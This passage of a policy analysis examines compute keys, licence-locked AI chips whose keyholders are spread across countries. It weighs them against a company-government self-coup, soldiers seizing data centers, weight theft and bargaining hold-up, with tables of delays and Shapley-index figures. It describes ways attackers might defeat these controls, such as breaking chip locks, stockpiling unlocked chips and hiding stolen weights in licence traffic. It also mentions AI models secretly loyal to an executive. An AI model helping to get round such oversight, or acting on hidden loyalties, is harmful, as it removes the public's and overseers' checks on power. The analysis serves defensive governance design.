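Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. For now, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's sensitive systems.

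Katsas's reasoning matters for compute keys if it stands. Chips designed to stop when an operating licence expires can shut down during a military operation. A government could cite the ruling to refuse such chips for military work or to demand an override, and an override held by the head of government defeats the purpose of the keys.

An outside veto over government operations should belong to someone with more public standing than a supplier. The government's side has a respectable argument against leaving it with a company. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, supported the designation in court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said that a company is free to decline military business, but cannot embed itself in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters didn't choose Amodei, and in ordinary times that is a good reason not to let one supplier decide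 what an elected government may do. It is a much weaker reason for having no outside veto at all, because officials planning a coup will also call their operations lawful.

The dispute shows that a leading company and its government can disagree openly for most of a year, with serious consequences. But the department did not announce that it wanted to do anything illegal, and refusing an openly illegal request would have been quite different. There is also a selection effect, because this dispute became public only when the two sides disagreed, while companies that accept the government's terms announce a contract or nothing.

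### Who was allowed to use Claude Mythos

During the legal dispute, other parts of the government were trying to get more from Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. It released the model only to selected organizations, for defensive work, under Project Glasswing.

Mills reported that about 40 organizations had access at first and that Anthropic had named only 12. One source said the unnamed ones included the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department. So one part of the department was using Anthropic's most powerful model while another was arguing that the company was a security risk. British agencies had access through the UK's AI Security Institute. American officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating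 access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By the end of April the White House was working on a way to bring Anthropic back into government.

At first, Anthropic alone decided who could use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* quotes the company's reason: "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now." When Anthropic planned to add about 70 companies, bringing the total to roughly 120 organizations, the White House told the company it objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House was concerned about security and about Anthropic having less compute than its competitors, The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that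 Anthropic had won American approval to restore some access to a later model, Mythos 5, after resolving the administration's security concerns.

Within three months, the company needed the executive branch's approval for a decision it had previously made alone. Both sides had sensible reasons, since a model that automates hacking is dangerous in the wrong hands. But a company and government that were preparing a power grab would give the same reasons. Forethought warns that executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the best AI on security grounds. An outsider who sees only a short list of approved users can't tell whether access was restricted for safety or to prepare a power grab.

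British access is therefore useful. A foreign agency that can test a model can find out what the model is capable of without relying on the company or the White House. The agency can't stop anyone from using the model, but it could warn others.

The American government was not united either. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the Anthropic blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Such disagreement slows a conspiracy only while the president tolerates it, because both departments answer to him.

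### Contracts and a national AI project

Forethought recommends that AI companies write rules against helping with coups into their terms of service for government contracts. It also recommends that governments use their purchasing rules to make companies audit their models for secret loyalties and guard against their own executives. Together these terms would give each side a veto, since the company could refuse to supply a system built to obey one leader and the government could refuse to buy one that might secretly obey the company.

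The terms restrain a leader who acts alone, but the two parties to a contract can usually agree to change it. Anthropic's limits were also weak because nothing technical enforced them.

A third party could solve part of this problem. A law could require that any change to the terms on coups be disclosed to the legislature and a foreign keyholder, and that the chips reject the new terms for 90 days. The company and the government could still agree on a change quickly, but they would have to disclose it and wait. They could also change the law, though that would be harder to do quietly.

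A single national AI project would remove the separation that makes such contracts possible. Forethought advises governments to avoid one unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to design it to resist coups if they build it. One project would be easier to guard against spies, would end the race between domestic companies, and would be the easiest place to install compute keys. But no domestic rival would have a model to match its own, and its managers would work for the people meant to supervise it. If a government builds one anyway, it should give outside keyholders their keys before the project has a model worth stealing, because afterwards neither the managers nor the president will have much reason to share them.

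### Foreign signatures and foreign root keys

Allied countries and international bodies are the obvious keyholders to add, since neither the company nor its host government appoints them. A foreign veto has an extra advantage against a president acting alone, who may not know how to run the machines without the foreign keyholder's approval, but it loses that advantage when the company joins in.

If the model is already running, MacAskill's split weights no longer protect it, and the company's engineers can keep it going. A foreign veto might then cause a delay of only hours. It would delay a new training run for longer. Suppose a run takes three months on all of a company's chips, but a third of them are older ones without locks. On those alone, the run would take about nine months if nothing else slowed it down. The veto would therefore delay the run by about six months, or less if the government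 could add unlocked chips from its own laboratories or from other companies.

The conspirators could also attack the locks on the chips themselves. A chip checks approval software against a root key, the signing key at the top of its chain of trust, to determine whether to accept it. If that key is held abroad, the company cannot issue an update that accepts new keyholders, and the host government cannot order anyone at home to issue one. But the large American chip designers, such as Nvidia, would normally hold the root keys for their own products, even though factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. The companies and government that moving the keys abroad is meant to restrain would have to decide to move them.

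A company and its host government acting together have the chips and skilled engineers, and they don't have to fear the police. A thief who breaks into a data center has only a few hours with the hardware, but they can take as long as they like and ruin a thousand chips while learning how to open the next one. Until chips have tamper resistance that can withstand a state, the locks on them might hold for only weeks or months. With that resistance, they might hold for a year or more, though nobody has tested this.

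The other part of the delay depends on how long the operating licences last. If they last 90 days, the alliance can renew just before its power grab and have three months to work on the locks before any chip stops. Seven-day licences cut that to a week, but a broken link or a strike at the foreign body could then halt the company's legitimate business in any week. Ninety days is much too long for this attacker. A week or two seems about right, with several foreign bodies able to renew the licences so that one failure doesn't stop everything.

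### Chip supply as an informal veto

Foreign suppliers already have a kind of veto that requires no cryptography. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory used with them. Any of these three governments could respond to a coup by blocking shipments. It could do this without a seat on a committee, and the host could not outvote it.

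This veto works slowly, however, because chips already in a data center keep running after the supplier stops selling. Suppose that in the first year of an embargo, a tenth of the alliance's chips fail, it gets no new ones, and better software triples what each working chip can do. The alliance would end the year with 2.7 times as much effective compute as it started with. It would fall behind rivals who were still buying chips, but a leader who wants to control one country only needs to stay ahead of its citizens and army. The alliance could also stockpile chips beforehand and call it preparation for a crisis over Taiwan.

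An embargo would hurt a power grab that still needed several years of compute growth, so it works better as a deterrent to a long plan than as a defense against a coup already under way. The suppliers would also have to accept large losses, because they depend on American customers and components, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support. The suppliers' veto weakens further with every advanced chip plant that the host country builds at home.

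### Multi-sovereign deterrence

A more ambitious proposal, multi-sovereign deterrence, would give other countries two separate ways to stop a dangerous project. Most frontier compute would move into a few secure facilities under an international organization, which could cut off access to chips and models. Its decision-making would initially resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of former enemies under a common authority in the 1950s. Each member state would also keep its own means of monitoring and halting AI work, ranging from collective off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by one state alone. The two layers are meant to let the organization and its member states stop each other.

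The proposal builds on mutual assured AI malfunction, the idea that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed to threaten their survival. They might start by launching cyberattacks or disrupting the chip supply, and could escalate to missile strikes on data centers. The proposal also aims to prevent a small group from taking over its own country.

When a company and its government act together, the pooled facilities are the valuable part of the system. If most of the chips are in other countries, the alliance can't seize them by passing a law, and the international staff can refuse access no matter what the company's engineers know. The off-switches help for the same reason, as long as each one disables the chips themselves and not just their network connection. The alliance would still have whatever compute stayed outside the system, which could be enough to run a finished model.

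The threat of intervention by a single state is a much weaker deterrent. It is somewhat believable when one great power is about to dominate another. But no European government is likely to bomb a data center in Virginia because an American president has postponed an election, and the conspirators would know this. A state willing to attack might also do so by mistake, since a coup being prepared inside a data center looks much like ordinary government work.

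Getting the leading country to join is harder still. According to the proposal, staying out would be self-defeating because rivals who fear domination may attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. It calls for European states to form an early coalition and announce in advance what would make them intervene. This pressure might persuade a government that is unsure of its lead to join, but one that expects to win would probably see it as a reason to move faster.

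### Rivals, legislators and publicity

Competition between AI companies protects against exclusive access to the most capable models. If three firms have similar models, a president who has captured one of them doesn't have AI far stronger than everyone else's. Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

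But a company's refusal matters less when its competitors can supply the same thing. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal message as "safety theater". Google and xAI expanded their military work too. If four companies could supply what a president wants, and each had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a single supplier. A law could preserve competition without weakening refusals by applying the same limits to every supplier, so that a government gains nothing by moving to the next one. Rivals in another country are safer still, because the host government can't force them to hand over a model.

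Employees can also disagree with their employers. Less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its deal, staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic. A conspiracy would have to worry about such employees for as long as it needed them.

A legislature with its own access to frontier AI could check what officials tell it and get advice that doesn't come from the executive. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the American government. But the agreement was with the General Services Administration, an executive agency, which suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform as soon as Trump ordered agencies to stop using them. Legislators need a contract in their own name and computers that the executive can't switch off. They also need more than one supplier, preferably including a foreign one, because a company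 in a conspiracy could give them a weaker model or one secretly loyal to the conspirators.

This access makes it more likely that someone with the legal power to object will notice a power grab in time, but it doesn't delay one by itself.

Publicity helped Anthropic because its opponents acted so openly. Trump and Hegseth posted their orders on social media, and Lin used their words as evidence that they had acted to punish criticism. The company's supporters in court included 149 former judges and a group of former military leaders. A president who had a quiet agreement with a company would post nothing, and the company would not sue. The public would learn of the agreement only through a leak, or if foreign agencies noticed that a data center was still drawing full power after its licences should have expired.

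### How long each safeguard holds

The delays in this table are rough guesses, and they assume that the alliance starts with control of the data centers.

| Safeguard | How the alliance gets past it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in a contract between the two | Amends them by agreement | None, or the length of a compulsory notice period |
| Keys held by domestic courts and citizens | Emergency law, arrests, a changed list of keys | Days to a few months |
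| Foreign signatures | Keeps running decrypted models; trains new ones on unlocked chips | Hours for a running model, months for a new one |
| Root keys abroad | Opens or replaces the locked hardware | The rest of the current licence, then weeks with today's hardware, perhaps a year or more with better locks |
| Foreign chip supply | Uses existing chips and stockpiles | None at first, a growing handicap after a year or two |
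| Pooled facilities abroad | Rebuilds at home with leftover chips | Months to years |
| Rival companies | Buys, threatens or nationalises them | Weeks to months at home, much longer abroad |

The alliance can amend the contract, study the locks and stockpile chips at the same time, so the total delay is closer to the longest of these delays than to their sum. The alliance can also start before anyone suspects a plot. Only the pooled facilities and rivals abroad might stop the attempt altogether, and the host government would have to agree to the pooling while it was still behaving well.

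Delay still helps against this alliance because the partners have good reasons to distrust each other. Forethought points out that a successful coup leader could use AI to replace even close allies. A president has to wonder whether the company's model is secretly loyal to the chief executive, who in turn has to wonder why a president with an obedient AI army would go on sharing power. They can't settle this with a contract because neither could enforce it after the coup. A six-month delay gives them time to start checking each other's work and perhaps to look for protection elsewhere.

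Designers can help each side discover threats from the other by keeping the company's and government's technical teams separate, even when the two are on good terms. If government auditors work independently of the company and have their own access to the model and its training data, the president can find out whether the model has a secret loyalty to the chief executive. If the company's engineers can see what the government wants a model to do, the chief executive can find out whether the government no longer needs the company. Merging the teams for efficiency would keep both leaders from learning of these threats.

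## Seizure of data centers by armed force or a foreign state

Compute keys should work better against soldiers who storm a data center than against most other attackers. The soldiers would control the building and the chips, but not the person in another country whose signature the chips need to keep running. They would also have only the staff on shift to help them, whereas a company and its government acting together would have engineers who know the machines. How much better the keys work depends on how long the chips can run without a new signature and on what the soldiers came for.

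Nobody has reported an army capturing an AI data center to use it. The evidence comes from two hardware designs, two coups near nuclear weapons, and air strikes on data centers in 2026.

### Holding the building

When soldiers seize a data center, any model that was serving customers is still running, with its weights decrypted and its licences valid. But the soldiers have to keep the site operating, and their opponents may be able to cut off its electricity.

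The Turkish government cut off outside power to Incirlik air base during the failed coup of July 2016. *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the outage lasted about six days and that the base launched aircraft on backup generators. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) cites unofficial reports that the United States stored about 50 nuclear bombs there. On the night of the coup, a Turkish tanker aircraft took off from Incirlik to refuel the jets that bombed the Turkish parliament. The base's Turkish commander begged the Americans for asylum, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016). The Americans refused, and the authorities later arrested him.

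Woolf doesn't mention any attempt on the bombs. They were kept in underground vaults behind American guards and reportedly had locks called permissive action links. Most experts thought the bombs were secure, though some speculated that a determined group with inside help could get into the vaults and eventually disable the locks. The group would have had to do this while American and NATO forces used deadly force to retake the weapons. Woolf explains that the vaults and locks are designed to delay intruders until security forces restore control.

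A lock on a data center also mainly delays the attackers, which helps a lot if loyal troops are an hour away but much less if no one is coming to retake the site.

### An off-switch inside the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a lock to stop unauthorized people from using AI chips they have obtained. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, scattered among the circuits that do the computing. Each block would perform a simple function that the chip needs to work, such as routing data, and would stop when its operating licence ran out.

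To renew a licence, the block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever grants licences. They sign a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit. The next request will contain a different number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The chip stores only the public key, so taking it apart doesn't reveal the private key used to sign licences. Petrie leaves open who should grant licences, but recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the private key.

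A valid licence adds to an allowance stored in the block. Every operation uses one unit, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero, even if soldiers have cut the cables.

To use a chip without a licence, attackers would need to disable most of its blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits, and repeat this for every other chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100.

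The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. An invader who unplugs chips and ships them home therefore needs new licences to use them. If a government cuts the power to a captured data center, the remaining allowance disappears once the generators run out of fuel. Staff could get the same result by switching the machines off before the soldiers reach them. But after an ordinary power failure, every chip would also need a new licence before work could resume.

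The allowance also counts operations instead of days, so it lasts twice as long if attackers run the chips at half speed. A licence that expired on a fixed date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that nobody could turn back.

### How long a captured data center keeps running

Suppose the chips run at full speed and the operator renews each licence just as it expires. If soldiers arrive at a random moment, the time left on the licence is equally likely to be anything from zero to its full length, T, and averages T/2. On average, a three-month licence leaves the soldiers about 45 days of computing, and a ten-minute licence leaves them five minutes. They get more if the chips only slow down, rather than stop, when the licence expires.

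The average doesn't show what the attackers could finish in that time. A job that takes L days has a (T − L)/T chance of finishing before the licence expires, or no chance if L is longer than T.

| Licence length | Average time left | Chance of finishing a one-day job | Chance of finishing a 30-day job | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 99% | 67% | 4 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 86% | 0% | 52 |
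| 1 day | 12 hours | 0% | 0% | 365 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 0% | 0% | 52,560 |

Attackers with a friend on the staff can do better by waiting for a renewal, which gives them the whole of T.

A sensible operator renews licences well before they expire, which also gives attackers more time. If licences last T days and the operator renews them every R days, the soldiers will find between T − R and T days left, or T − R/2 on average. A seven-day licence renewed daily gives them an average of six and a half days, compared with three and a half if it were renewed only at expiry. Daily renewal also lets the data center lose contact with its keyholders for six days without stopping. The outage that the data center can survive and the minimum time that attackers can count on are both T − R, so a designer can't increase one without increasing the other.

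Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators who lose their connection have time to restore it by another route, such as a satellite link, or to carry the requests and licences on storage devices. A hypothetical example shows why much shorter licences are hard to justify. Suppose a data center loses contact with its keyholders for more than ten minutes ten times a year, and for more than a day once every five years. Suppose it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being the target of an armed seizure. If it must stop after ten minutes without contact, there will be about 10,000 needless stoppages for every seizure. If it must stop after a day, there will be about 200.

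Licence lengths can vary by site. A data center near a hostile border could have licences that last a day or two, while one far from any foreign army could have longer ones, unless the worry is that its own government will seize it.

### Pressure on people

Once soldiers learn that the chips will stop without a renewed licence, they are likely to threaten the staff to get one. Technicians can keep the cooling working, but if they hold no compute keys, they can't sign a renewal. This protects them only if the soldiers know it. A company should therefore make it widely known that nobody on site can renew a licence, as some shops do with notices that staff can't open the safe.

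The soldiers might still threaten their hostages to make distant keyholders sign. The keyholders could agree in advance never to renew licences at a captured site, and publish the agreement so that attackers know they would gain nothing by taking hostages. But the keyholders probably would not all keep to it while someone was threatening to shoot a technician. The agreement would be more likely to hold if renewing a licence required signatures from several keyholders in different countries.

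Keyholders would also need to know which chips were at the captured site, and the random number in Petrie's design doesn't identify a chip. One variant replaces it with a permanent identification number plus a counter. Petrie also suggests separate licensing keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. Either feature could let keyholders cut off one data center while the others kept working.

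A keyholder captured by soldiers needs a way to appear to cooperate. Some burglar alarms accept a second code that switches off the siren and silently calls the police. A signing device could also accept a second code, one that produces a normal-looking approval with a hidden mark only the other keyholders can read. If a run needs several approvals, the others can refuse when they see the mark, and the captors may not realise why. Knowing that two codes exist wouldn't help the captors much, because both would appear to work.

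A duress code is less useful when one keyholder's approval is enough to start the chips. The chips either start, which gives the attackers what they want, or fail to start, which puts the keyholder in danger. As a compromise, the duress code could let the chips run for an hour while someone sends help. Keyholders will sometimes enter the duress code by mistake, so the others would need a quick way to check before treating it as a kidnapping.

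### Breaking the locks

Attackers who run out of licences can try to defeat the hardware. Petrie mainly considers a secret private project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Stopping a state that openly holds the chips and has its own experts is a more ambitious goal.

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), the design that seals a chip in an enclosure with a guarantee processor, adds a physical barrier. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. This is useful under a treaty, because a state that cheats in secret wants to avoid discovery, but soldiers who have seized the building don't care whether they leave traces. Protecting the chip from them requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which uses sensors to detect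 a breach and permanently disables the chip before anyone can bypass its rules or extract its keys. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

Such enclosures are hard to build for AI chips. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to get out without leaving an opening for tools. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop, but one breach would expose every chip inside, and technicians couldn't open it to replace a broken one. Petrie and Aarne knew of only four devices on sale with the highest rating for sealed cryptographic hardware, all much smaller than a rack of AI chips. Nobody has publicly broken those four, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even today's best enclosures. They can't say what that would cost per chip.

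The work needed to unlock each chip may matter more than whether a state can unlock one. An army laboratory with 100 teams, each taking a day to unlock a chip, would need almost three years to unlock 100,000 chips, by which time they would be out of date. But if the laboratory found one flaw that unlocked them all, it would need only as long as it took to find the flaw. Petrie therefore wants each chip to contain several kinds of security block that use different cryptography or, in some cases, none.

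Attackers who have enough unlocked chips of their own can skip this work, and unlocked chips will be common for years after manufacturers start building in locks. For these attackers, the most valuable thing in a captured data center may be a copy of the model weights.

### Where the keyholders have to be

| Attacker | Who might retake the site | Where the keyholders need to be |
|---|---|---|
| Mutineers | Loyal troops, within hours or days | Away from the base, with some outside the capital |
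| Host government sending troops | Nobody inside the country | Abroad |
| Invader | The defending army, perhaps after months or years | Beyond any territory the invader could occupy |
| Foreign state that steals weights | Nobody, since the thief has a copy | Anywhere, if their key shares are on separate, well-guarded systems |

Mutineers are the easiest to stop because they usually win or lose quickly. The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey failed before power was restored at Incirlik air base. Keyholders in the lawful government could refuse mutineers for a few days, but not if they all worked in one building, which the mutineers might bomb, as the Turkish plotters bombed parliament.

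A host government might send troops into a data center that a foreign company owns. It could coerce keyholders in its own country as easily as in a self-coup, so the obvious choice is keyholders in the company's home country, which has its own reasons to protect the chips.

An invaded government needs its remaining data centers to keep working, even if the war cuts it off from the rest of the world, but wants the captured ones to stop. It could keep enough keyholders at home to run the compute, and store backup keys in allied countries in case the capital falls. The other keyholders would then need to be able to cancel a captured minister's key, or the invader could collect signatures as it advanced.

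### Stolen weights

A foreign state that steals a model's weights doesn't need to seize the data center. It can run the model on its own chips, without renewing a licence or asking keyholders for approval. The owner still has the original weights and may not learn of the theft for months.

Splitting the decryption key among keyholders helps if a thief gets only the encrypted file, because the thief must then also get enough of the keyholders' shares to decrypt it. The thief can try to hack the keyholders from anywhere, so the security of each keyholder's computer matters much more than the country it is in.

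While a model is running, the chips pass decrypted pieces of it to one another. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting this traffic so that someone tapping the wires learns nothing. They estimate that on an H100, encrypting traffic to the wider network would take computing power equal to about 0.5 percent of the chip's capacity, compared with 3 percent for the fast links between neighbouring chips and 11 percent for the chip's own memory. The first two seem acceptable for a model that a foreign state badly wants.

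Short licences are a good defense against soldiers, but they make it somewhat easier to steal model weights from a data center. Some operators protect the weights by cutting the data center off from outside networks, but licence requests still have to get out. Petrie puts these requests at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that this may raise concerns about leaks. If each chip sends a request of that size, 100,000 chips would send out one gigabyte a day with daily licences and 144 gigabytes a day with ten-minute licences. A thief who managed to hide stolen data in that traffic would need nearly three years to remove a one-terabyte model with daily licences, and about a week with ten-minute licences.

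### Destroying the compute

People losing control of a data center may prefer to destroy its contents. France faced a similar choice in April 1961, when four generals launched a coup against President Charles de Gaulle to keep Algeria French. Scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test in the Algerian Sahara. They exploded the bomb on 25 April, as the coup was failing, even though bad weather threatened their measurements. Yves Rocard, a physicist in the French nuclear program, later said the purpose was to make sure the rebels found no bomb at the site.

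Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), which summarizes research by Bruno Tertrais, reports that the plotters seemed uninterested in the device or unaware of its value. It also reports that de Gaulle had a further motive for the test, which was to display his authority to the public, the army and the world. This account is less dramatic than the popular one, in which scientists raced to keep the bomb from the generals. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) still treats it as a question whether Paris moved the test forward because of the rebels.

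France lost little by exploding the bomb, because it had planned to do so anyway. Destroying a data center full of working chips could cost billions of dollars, and the officials who gave the order might know as little about the attackers' plans as the French government knew about the generals'. They should start with steps they can reverse. Switching off the power is enough to make Petrie's chips useless until the keyholders sign again. Deleting the decrypted weights also does very little damage, provided an encrypted copy survives elsewhere.

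Permanent destruction makes sense mainly against an invader with good laboratories and plenty of time, since mutineers will probably lose the site before they can open the chips. The order to destroy should also require more than one person's approval, so that a single saboteur can't give it.

### Attackers who only want the compute gone

In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that this was believed to be the first deliberate air attack on data centers in a conflict. An Iranian news agency said that Iran chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Nobody has established whether the strikes affected any military computing. Drones disrupted Amazon's Bahrain operations again later that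 month, according to *Live updates* (The National, 2026). *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon said in September it could not recover data stored only in the worst-hit facilities, although most customers had already moved to other regions.

After Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centers, Ukrainian drones took out three data centers in October that belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The buildings housed Yandex's supercomputers, which use American-designed chips that Russia can't easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

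Compute keys would have made no difference to any of these attacks. An attacker who only wants to deny the compute to someone else doesn't need it to run, so doesn't need anyone's approval. The attacker doesn't have to reach the chips either. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, said that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline. The useful defenses are backups, spare capacity elsewhere and perhaps air defense. A coup leader might also want to deny compute, for instance to deprive a loyal army of the AI it depends on, and keys wouldn't prevent that either.

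Licensing keys can even make it easier to deny others the use of chips. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never work again, and recommends encrypted backups in several distant places. Each backup then needs protection from theft. Tamper-responsive enclosures carry a similar risk, because a nearby explosion might set off their sensors and ruin chips that the blast had not damaged.

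Licences also give attackers more reason to cut submarine cables. Seventeen of these cables run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In October Iran's security chief threatened to attack both data centers and the cables that serve them if fighting resumed. Suppose a data center in the Gulf relied on ten-minute licences from keyholders in Europe. If an attacker broke that link by cutting cables, the data center would stop within minutes unless it had a satellite connection, even if no drone had struck it. The sites that most need short licences to protect against capture are often the ones most likely to lose contact with their keyholders. A government that used such a site for air defense would probably choose longer licences and accept more risk of capture.

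Companies could build data centers somewhere safer. The planned Stargate campus in the Emirates, which Iran has threatened by name, is reportedly under review. Moving such projects to the United States would make the chips much harder for Iran to hit, but it would also put more of the world's AI compute within reach of one president's troops.

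## Veto power over compute as bargaining leverage

Putting data centers or compute keys abroad can keep one president from controlling all of a country's AI. But it also lets someone abroad stop machines that other people depend on and ask for something in return for letting them run, which economists call hold-up. A keyholder might want money, a share in the technology, or a policy change unrelated to what the machines are running.

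The evidence on hold-up comes from economic theory, calculations for the invented seven-holder example, and a detailed proposal for chips whose rules several states would jointly control.

### How dependence creates leverage

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of an owner who installs a printing press for a publisher that has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Another publisher would pay $3,500 at most. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and refuse to pay more than $4,000. The owner loses $1,500 a day by agreeing, but would lose $2,000 a day by switching customers.

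The press's owner can also extract concessions from a newspaper that has no other press nearby by threatening to take the machine away. Doing so may be illegal, but the threat is still credible because even a short delay would cost the newspaper so much. Klein and colleagues suggest this may be why newspapers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who could tolerate delays, generally didn't.

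AI companies are in the newspaper's position. Their chips lose value quickly, and competitors keep training while those chips sit idle. If a keyholder refused to sign for no good reason, the company might give in before a court ordered the keyholder to sign.

Keyholders gain this power once their public keys are in the chips. The economist Oliver Williamson (2018) described how a buyer can begin with many bidders and end up dependent on a few, because equipment built for one partner is worth less to anyone else. A company planning a data center could ask a dozen countries to hold its keys and turn down any that demanded too much. After the manufacturer has stored three countries' keys in the chips, the company has to deal with those three, and it may have to bargain again whenever an operating licence needs renewing.

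A good contract would help, but nobody can foresee every dispute. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, imagines a power plant built next to a coal mine, with a long-term contract for its coal. Ten years later, the plant turns out to need coal with less ash, which the contract doesn't mention, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for it. Similarly, a contract might let keyholders refuse "dangerous" training runs but leave the parties to argue later about whether a new kind of model is dangerous.

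A power plant that expects such trouble may build at an equal distance from several mines, even if transport costs more. An AI company could build where it needs no foreign signature, or keep a reserve of unlocked chips. Klein and colleagues predict such precautions, including standby equipment that would otherwise not be worth having. With compute, they would also be dangerous, because a usurper would look for unlocked chips first.

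The power plant can also protect itself by buying the mine, but a company can't buy a keyholder without ending the keyholder's independence. Hart adds that buying the mine achieves little if nobody else can do the mine manager's job, because the manager can still demand a huge raise. So the features that protect keyholders from a head of government, such as personal keys and posts that the executive can't fill, also give them more bargaining power over an honest company.

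### What three vetoes cost

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) shows how the prospect of hold-up can deter an investment. A yacht's chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to a rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper and the customer to agree. An even three-way split would give the chef 80, less than the training costs, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef and the customer can hire another skipper and split the 240 evenly, which gives the chef 120 and makes the training worthwhile.

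An operator who needs the approval of n keyholders is one of n + 1 parties who must all agree. If they split the gain equally, the operator keeps 1/(n + 1) of it, which is half with one keyholder and a quarter with three. Suppose a data center costs $4 billion to build and would then earn $12 billion more than it costs to run. The operator would build it with one keyholder, expecting to keep $6 billion, but not with three, expecting to keep only $3 billion.

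*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) derives the even split from a model in which each party chooses how tough to be, and tougher bargaining by anyone raises the risk that the talks collapse. In that model, a more risk-averse party gets a smaller share. A company with loans to repay probably fears a collapse more than a foreign ministry does, so the company's share may be less than a quarter.

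Keyholders could compensate the company in advance for the leverage they will have later, for instance by paying part of the construction cost. Allies in a joint AI project might do this readily, but a court or a citizen panel has no money to offer.

Hart and Moore conclude that no more than one person should have veto power over an asset. Taken literally, this would rule out most compute keys. But their proof assumes that people invest in their own skills, and they say the result may not hold when people invest in physical equipment, which a data center mostly is. Their model also omits the risk that someone would use the asset to overthrow a government. For compute, it can be reasonable to accept some lost investment in exchange for protection against that risk, though the loss grows with every indispensable veto.

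### Leverage in the seven-holder example

The grouped rule from the seven-holder example has no single indispensable keyholder. A run needs signatures from one of two lab officers (L1, L2), one of three domestic public holders (G, C, P) and one of two foreign holders (A, I). The Shapley-Shubik index measures each holder's leverage under this rule. If the seven sign one after another, the holder whose signature first completes an authorised set is decisive. A holder's index is the proportion of all possible signing orders in which that holder is decisive.

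There are 5,040 orders. Each lab officer and each foreign holder is decisive in 972 of them, which gives an index of 27/140, or about 0.19. Each public holder is decisive in 384, which gives 8/105, or about 0.08.

The smaller groups gain because their members have fewer substitutes. L1 can be decisive only if L2 hasn't signed. The head of government, G, can be decisive only if neither the court officer nor the citizen panel has signed, which happens less often. The three public holders together also have less leverage (23 percent) than either pair (39 percent each). If the head of government were the only public holder, that key would have 53 percent. A government that asks for more keys of its own within the same group would therefore lose bargaining power by getting them, although its approval would be easier to get when someone is absent.

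Holders can recover leverage by acting together. If the ally and the international body agree to sign only as a pair, their combined index rises from 39 to 58 percent, because nobody can get one signature without the other. The index assumes that all orders are equally likely and that each holder bargains alone, but both assumptions would probably fail in real diplomacy.

The calculation can include the operator as an eighth party whose agreement is always necessary. Hart and Moore divide gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. By this measure, the operator keeps 49 percent of the gain under the grouped rule, about twice its share when it faces three indispensable vetoes. If one foreign holder asks for too much, the operator can go to the other.

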